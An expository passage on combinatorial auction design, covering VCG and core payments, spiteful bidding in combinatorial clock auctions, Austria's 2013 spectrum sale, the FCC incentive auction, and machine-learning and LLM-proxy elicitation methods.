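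The national company could reasonably complain that it offered $2 billion and lost to two companies that paid nothing. It and the government would both gain by ignoring the result and agreeing on a price of $1 billion for the pair. An outcome is in the core if no group of bidders could make a deal with the seller that both the group and the seller would prefer. In this example, the regional companies would have to pay at least $2 billion between them for the outcome to be in the core. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that whenever the VCG outcome is outside the core, the seller earns less than in any core outcome.

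In this example, revenue would rise from zero to $2 billion if one of the regional companies stayed away. Bidders can exploit this by raising their bids together. Suppose a licence is worth only $0.5 billion to each regional company, so the national company should win. If both regional companies bid $2 billion anyway, each gets a licence for nothing. If only one of them did so, it would still win, but it would pay 2 − 0.5 = $1.5 billion, more than the licence is worth to it.

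One company can also pose as both bidders. If it values one licence at $0.5 billion and the pair at $1 billion, it can register under two names, bid $2 billion for one licence under each name, and get both licences for free.

The payments can also discourage a useful merger. In the original example, the regional companies gain $4 billion between them. If they merged before the auction, they would pay $2 billion for the pair of licences, so they would merge only if the merger added more than $2 billion to the licences' value.

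These problems arise because the national company wants the licences only as a pair. If it would pay $1 billion for either licence alone, each regional company would pay $1 billion, and the false names and joint bids would no longer work. Ausubel and Milgrom prove more generally that if bidders might have any additive valuation, a seller can rule out these forms of manipulation only if every possible valuation satisfies gross substitutes. VCG is therefore least reliable when bids on bundles are most useful. Facebook has used it to sell advertising, where an advertiser doesn't usually need several slots together.

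Budget limits cause a different problem. Suppose a company has $1.2 billion to spend and never bids more than that. It values one licence at $1 billion and the pair at $2 billion. A second company bids $800 million for one licence, and a third either bids $1.1 billion for one or doesn't bid. If the first company could bid its full values, it would pay $800 million in both cases, winning one licence if the third company bids and the pair if it doesn't.

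With its bid for the pair capped at $1.2 billion, the company wins the pair only if it bids less than $400 million for a single licence. But if the third company bids $1.1 billion, the capped company has to bid more than $800 million to win a single licence. So it no longer has a dominant strategy, although its payment would always have been within its budget.

VCG can also look unfair. Suppose two identical items are for sale. One bidder offers 12 for one item and 13 for both, and the other offers 12 for one and 20 for both. Each wins one item, but the first pays 8 and the second pays 1.

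A seller can't fix low revenue just by changing the payment rule. If bidders' values are independent, any auction in which the equilibrium is always efficient and losers neither pay nor receive anything earns the same average revenue as VCG. To earn more, the seller has to give up some efficiency or change one of the other conditions.

### One price per licence

The simplest compromise is not to allow bids on bundles. In a simultaneous ascending auction, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has used to sell spectrum since 1994, each licence has its own rising price. Bidders can bid on any licence until bidding has stopped on all of them, and the highest bidder for each licence pays her bid. The rules are easy to follow, and similar licences tend to sell for similar prices. The drawback is demand reduction of the kind PageNet and Deutsche Telekom practised.

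Bidders who want several licences together also risk winning only some of them or paying more than the set is worth. Suppose the national company has the highest bid on both licences, at $0.9 billion each, and a rival then bids $1.2 billion for one of them. If the national company stops, it may have to pay $0.9 billion for a licence it can't use. If it bids $1.3 billion and wins, it pays $2.2 billion for a pair worth $2 billion. A company that foresees this may not bid for the pair at all.

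### Payments in the core

Another approach is to accept bids on bundles and raise the winners' payments until the outcome is in the core, as calculated from the bids. Ausubel and Milgrom's ascending proxy auction does this by having programs bid against one another. The version now common in spectrum sales calculates the payments directly, choosing the core payments with the lowest total and, among those, the ones closest to the VCG payments.

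In the sale to Xavier, Yasmin and Zoe, the VCG payments were 0 for Xavier and 20 for Yasmin, although Zoe had offered 40 for the pair. Payments in the core must total at least 40. Splitting the shortfall of 20 equally between the winners gives the core payments closest to VCG, 10 for Xavier and 30 for Yasmin.

According to *Incentives in Core-Selecting Auctions* (Milgrom and Day, 2006), choosing the core payments with the lowest total also ensures that the seller's revenue never falls when somebody bids more.

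The drawback is that a winner's own bid now affects what she pays. If Xavier reports 15 for item A instead of his true value of 30, he still wins. Yasmin's VCG payment rises to 25, because the others' reported value would be 40 without her and is 15 with her. The VCG payments now fall only 15 short of Zoe's bid of 40, and Xavier pays half of that shortfall, 7.50. He saves 2.50, and Yasmin pays 2.50 more. Yasmin has the same incentive to underbid, but if both understate their values too much, Zoe wins the pair.

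Goeree and Lien (2016), in *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, prove that if an auction's equilibrium outcome is always in the core with respect to bidders' true values, then every bidder gains exactly what she would gain in VCG. So if the VCG outcome is sometimes outside the core, no auction can always reach the core in equilibrium.

The proof combines two facts. First, no core outcome gives a bidder more than her VCG gain, so an auction that always reaches the core never does either. Second, core outcomes are efficient, and an efficient auction must give each bidder the same gain on average as VCG. Since her gain never exceeds her VCG gain but equals it on average, the two must be equal in practically every case.

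The theorem assumes that each bidder's information is independent of the others'. It covers any equilibrium in which bidders do their best given their beliefs about one another, so it applies even when the seller doesn't require dominant or ex post strategies.

It also rules out an auction that always ends at market-clearing prices in equilibrium, because those prices can exceed the VCG payments, as in Gul and Stacchetti's example with three identical units.

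Goeree and Lien calculate how much bidders shade their bids in a simple case. Two local bidders each want one item, which they value between 0 and 1, and a global bidder wants both items, which she values between 0 and 2. All values in these ranges are equally likely. The auction charges the core payments closest to the VCG payments. The global bidder still bids truthfully, because her payment depends only on the local bids.

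Suppose a local bidder with value $v$ raises her bid $b$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. With probability $\varepsilon/2$ this turns a loss into a win, and she then pays almost exactly $b$ and gains $v-b$. But if she would have won anyway against a global bid higher than her own, her payment rises by $\varepsilon/2$. The probability of this is $E/2$, where $E$ is the other local bidder's average bid. At her best bid, the gain equals the cost:

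$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(v-b) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\cdot\frac{E}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad v - b = \frac{E}{2}.$$

In equilibrium, each local bidder bids her value minus $3 - 2\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.17), or zero if her value is lower than that. The auction achieves 98% of VCG's average total value but only 91% of its revenue. Its outcomes are on average 26% further from the core than VCG's, even though the payments were changed to bring outcomes into the core.

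Other cases favor core payments. Goeree and Lien cite work by Ausubel and Baranov showing that core payments outperform VCG when the local bidders' values are correlated strongly enough. If bidders know one another's values, core payments also match VCG when the VCG outcome is in the core and earn the seller more when it isn't.

### The combinatorial clock auction

The combinatorial clock auction combines item prices, bids on bundles and core payments. Regulators in Switzerland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Austria, Britain and elsewhere have used it to sell mobile spectrum. *Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* (Janssen and Karamychev, 2013) describes how it works.

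In the clock phase, the auctioneer announces a price per block of spectrum in each frequency band, and bidders say how many blocks they want at those prices. The price rises in every band where demand exceeds supply. The phase ends when no band has excess demand, but no bidder has won any blocks at that point.

In the supplementary round that follows, each bidder submits sealed bids for as many bundles as she likes. The auctioneer chooses the combination of bids with the highest total, taking at most one from each bidder, and charges the VCG payments, or core payments if the VCG outcome is outside the core.

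Two rules link the clock phase to the supplementary round. Each block carries a number of eligibility points, and a bidder can't ask for a bundle with more points than the one she asked for in the previous round. In the supplementary round, she can bid any amount for the bundle she wanted at the end of the clock phase. The prices at which she gave up the chance to ask for other bundles limit how much more she can bid for them. If a larger bundle cost 7 more than the one she asked for at that point, she can bid at most 7 more for it.

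In a model with two bidders and one divisible good, Jonathan Levin and Andrzej Skrzypacz show that truthful bidding is one equilibrium among others when bidders care only about what they win and what they pay. A bidder's sealed bids for bundles she doesn't win don't affect her own payment, so she has no reason to prefer one amount to another. But they affect her rival's payment, so the final prices can differ widely from those under truthful bidding.

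### Bids that are meant to lose

Xavier's payment depended on answers that Yasmin had no stake in, so she might have answered carelessly. Phone companies may deliberately answer in ways that raise their rivals' payments, because a rival that spends more on licences may find it harder to finance its network. Managers also look bad if a competitor gets better spectrum for less money.

Janssen and Karamychev assume that companies have a slight preference for raising their rivals' payments. Each company cares first about its own gain, and tries to make rivals pay more only when this doesn't reduce that gain. Even this slight preference means that truthful bidding is no longer a dominant strategy in VCG. Overbidding to raise rivals' payments is risky in the sealed auction, because a company that bids too much for a bundle might win it. The tactic is safer in the combinatorial clock auction, because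 each company learns during the clock phase how high its rivals can bid.

In the example, three identical companies compete for three blocks in each of two bands. A company can bid for at most three blocks. If they all bid straightforwardly, the clock phase ends when each asks for one block in each band. The table shows the value of each bundle to a company, and the highest bids the company could make if it bid 24 for one block in each band.

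| Blocks in the first band | Blocks in the second band | Value | Highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 24 |
| 2 | 1 | 46.5 | 31 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 35 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 38 |

If all three make these bids, each wins one block in each band, for total bids of 72. The best alternative gives three blocks in the first band to one company and three in the second to another, for a total of 33 + 38 = 71. The companies can safely bid for three blocks in one band, although those bundles are worth nothing to them, because the bids can't win. But these bids raise each winner's payment to 71 − 48 = 23, compared with 96.5 − 80 = 16.5 if all had bid truthfully for every bundle.

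Janssen and Karamychev prove that rational companies end up bidding this way under four conditions. Each company must have bid truthfully in the clock phase, supply must match demand when that phase ends, and each company must value the final bundle at more than the highest payment its rivals can force on it. The companies must also expect one another not to bid for smaller bundles. If a rival did, its small bundle might fit together with one of the large ones, and a company could win three blocks it had no use for.

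The tactic gives a company a reason to misreport its demand in the clock phase too. Janssen and Karamychev find that a company may spend another round asking for a larger bundle than it wants, because this lets it bid more for large bundles later. In Levin and Skrzypacz's model, bidders with the same slight preference instead ask for less than they want. The results seem to differ because small bundles are worth a lot in that model but little to a phone company that needs a minimum amount of spectrum to serve its customers.

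When budgets are limited, a company can also gain an advantage over its rivals by bidding above its budget. A company that never does so can't make high bids for large bundles, so its rivals pay little. If a rival makes such bids, expecting them to lose, the cautious company pays more than the rival for similar spectrum. If both companies bid this way, they may have to pay more than they can afford.

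The published version of *Spiteful bidding and gaming in combinatorial clock auctions* (2016) concludes that truthful bidding isn't an equilibrium in the combinatorial clock auction once companies want to raise their rivals' costs. It also cites experiments by Martin Bichler and colleagues in which this auction was less efficient than the simultaneous ascending auction. The experimenters attributed the difference to bidders leaving out bids for many bundles.

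### Austria's sale of 2013

Austria sold 28 blocks of mobile spectrum between 9 September and 21 October 2013, and only three companies took part. RTR, the telecommunications regulator, published what each won and paid.

| Company | Spectrum won | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Telekom Austria | 2 × 70 MHz | €1,030 million |
| T-Mobile Austria | 2 × 45 MHz | €654 million |
| Hutchison Drei Austria | 2 × 25 MHz | €330 million |

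The clock phase ended in round 72 at just over €2 billion, according to RTR's *Result of the 2013 multiband auction driven by consistently offensive bidding strategy* (2013). Under the payment rule, the companies would have owed about €770 million at that point. Four blocks were still unsold, and Telekom Austria Group says it won all four in the supplementary round.

In that round, the three companies submitted more than 4,000 sealed bids. More than 65% were for the largest combinations the rules allowed, about half of the spectrum, and most came close to the price limits. RTR noted that such bids rarely win but considerably affected the other bidders' prices. Without them, revenue would have been about €1 billion, so losing bids accounted for roughly half of the €2.01 billion Austria collected.

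RTR blames the companies' aggressive bidding, not the rules, and calls the auction design state of the art. Janssen and Karamychev think the rules encouraged this bidding, which closely matches their predictions. We can't tell from the bids why the companies made them. A company might really have wanted half of the spectrum, for instance to keep a competitor from getting enough. But the companies sometimes bid only 60% to 70% of the price limits on small bundles, which fits Janssen and Karamychev's account, since bids on small bundles make the high losing bids risky.

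The same account may explain why prices were much higher than expected in the Irish and Dutch auctions of 2012 but were thought low in the British auction of 2013. In Ireland and the Netherlands, existing operators had to win back enough spectrum to keep serving their customers, so they had little reason to bid for small bundles. Britain sold only new spectrum, so small bundles were a more realistic option there.

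### Buying back television channels

The US incentive auction of 2016–2017 gave up efficiency to make bidding simple. The FCC bought broadcasting rights from television stations and sold the freed frequencies to wireless companies. The remaining stations had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another. There were too many stations to compute exactly which ones were best to buy, which also ruled out exact VCG payments.

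The FCC bought the rights in a reverse clock auction. It first offered each station a high price to give up its channel, then lowered the offers round by round. A station that refused an offer stayed on the air. Before lowering a station's offer, the FCC's software checked whether that station could still fit alongside the stations that had already refused. If it couldn't, or if the software found no answer in time, the offer stopped falling and the FCC bought its rights at that price.

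Accepting every offer above the station's value is an obviously dominant strategy for the owner of a single station, and an owner who sells never reveals the lowest price they would have taken. The auction also guaranteed that the remaining stations would fit into the available channels.

The FCC's descending-price auction could not guarantee that it would buy the set of stations with the least total value to their owners. Suppose there is room to keep either one large station on the air, worth $10 million to its owner, or two small ones, worth $6 million each. Buying the large station would lose $10 million of value, while buying the small ones would lose $12 million. But if all the offers fall together, the large station refuses first, at just under $10 million, and stays on the air. The small stations then no longer fit, so the FCC buys both for about $10 million each.

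If the large station's offer were always twice as high as the others, the small stations would refuse first, and the FCC would buy the large one for about $12 million. The FCC did vary its offers based on how many people a station reached and how much it interfered with other stations. Such a formula can improve the result, but no formula fixed in advance is right for every set of values.

An owner of several stations could also gain by keeping one on the air to stop the offers for the others from falling, which is the seller's version of demand reduction.

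The FCC first tried to free 126 MHz but lowered its target three times because the wireless companies' bids did not cover the cost of buying the stations. It finally freed 84 MHz and paid about $10 billion to 175 stations, while the wireless companies bid $19.8 billion.

### Letting a program choose the questions

Recent designs use machine learning to find a good allocation with fewer questions. In *Machine Learning-powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2024), Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues use the bundles each bidder has asked for so far to train a model of her valuation. The auctioneer then looks for the item prices at which predicted demand comes closest to matching supply, and asks the bidders what they want at those prices.

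To find these prices, the auctioneer minimizes the function $L(p)$ that Ausubel and others used for ascending auctions, but with predicted valuations instead of true ones. Prices can jump to a promising level instead of climbing towards it. In simulated spectrum sales with 18 to 98 items, the design achieved higher efficiency than the ordinary combinatorial clock auction and needed fewer rounds.

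The same researchers then added questions about the values of particular bundles. *Prices, Bids, Values* (2024) reports that this hybrid's efficiency loss was up to ten times smaller than that of the best earlier machine-learning design, and that it asked up to 58% fewer questions. The earlier designs asked each bidder up to 100 questions, far fewer than the number of possible bundles even in the smallest of these sales.

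These auctions have weaker theoretical guarantees about incentives. The ex post guarantee holds for auctions that always reach the VCG outcome, and an auction that stops after 100 questions may not reach it.

The VCG proof also assumes that a bidder can't influence the total value the others could achieve without her. Here, her answers affect which questions the others are asked, and so how much the auctioneer learns about their values. The case for honesty is therefore that a bidder would find it hard to work out a profitable lie, though nobody has proved it impossible.

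Language models could reduce the work further by acting as the bidder's proxy. In *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (2025), Huang, Marmolejo-Cossío and colleagues let a bidder describe what she wants in ordinary language to a proxy, which estimates her values and answers the auctioneer for her. Their best proxy reached approximately efficient outcomes with a fifth as many questions as a classical learning method. The tests used simulated bidders who described their values honestly, so they don't show whether a real company would tell the proxy the truth.
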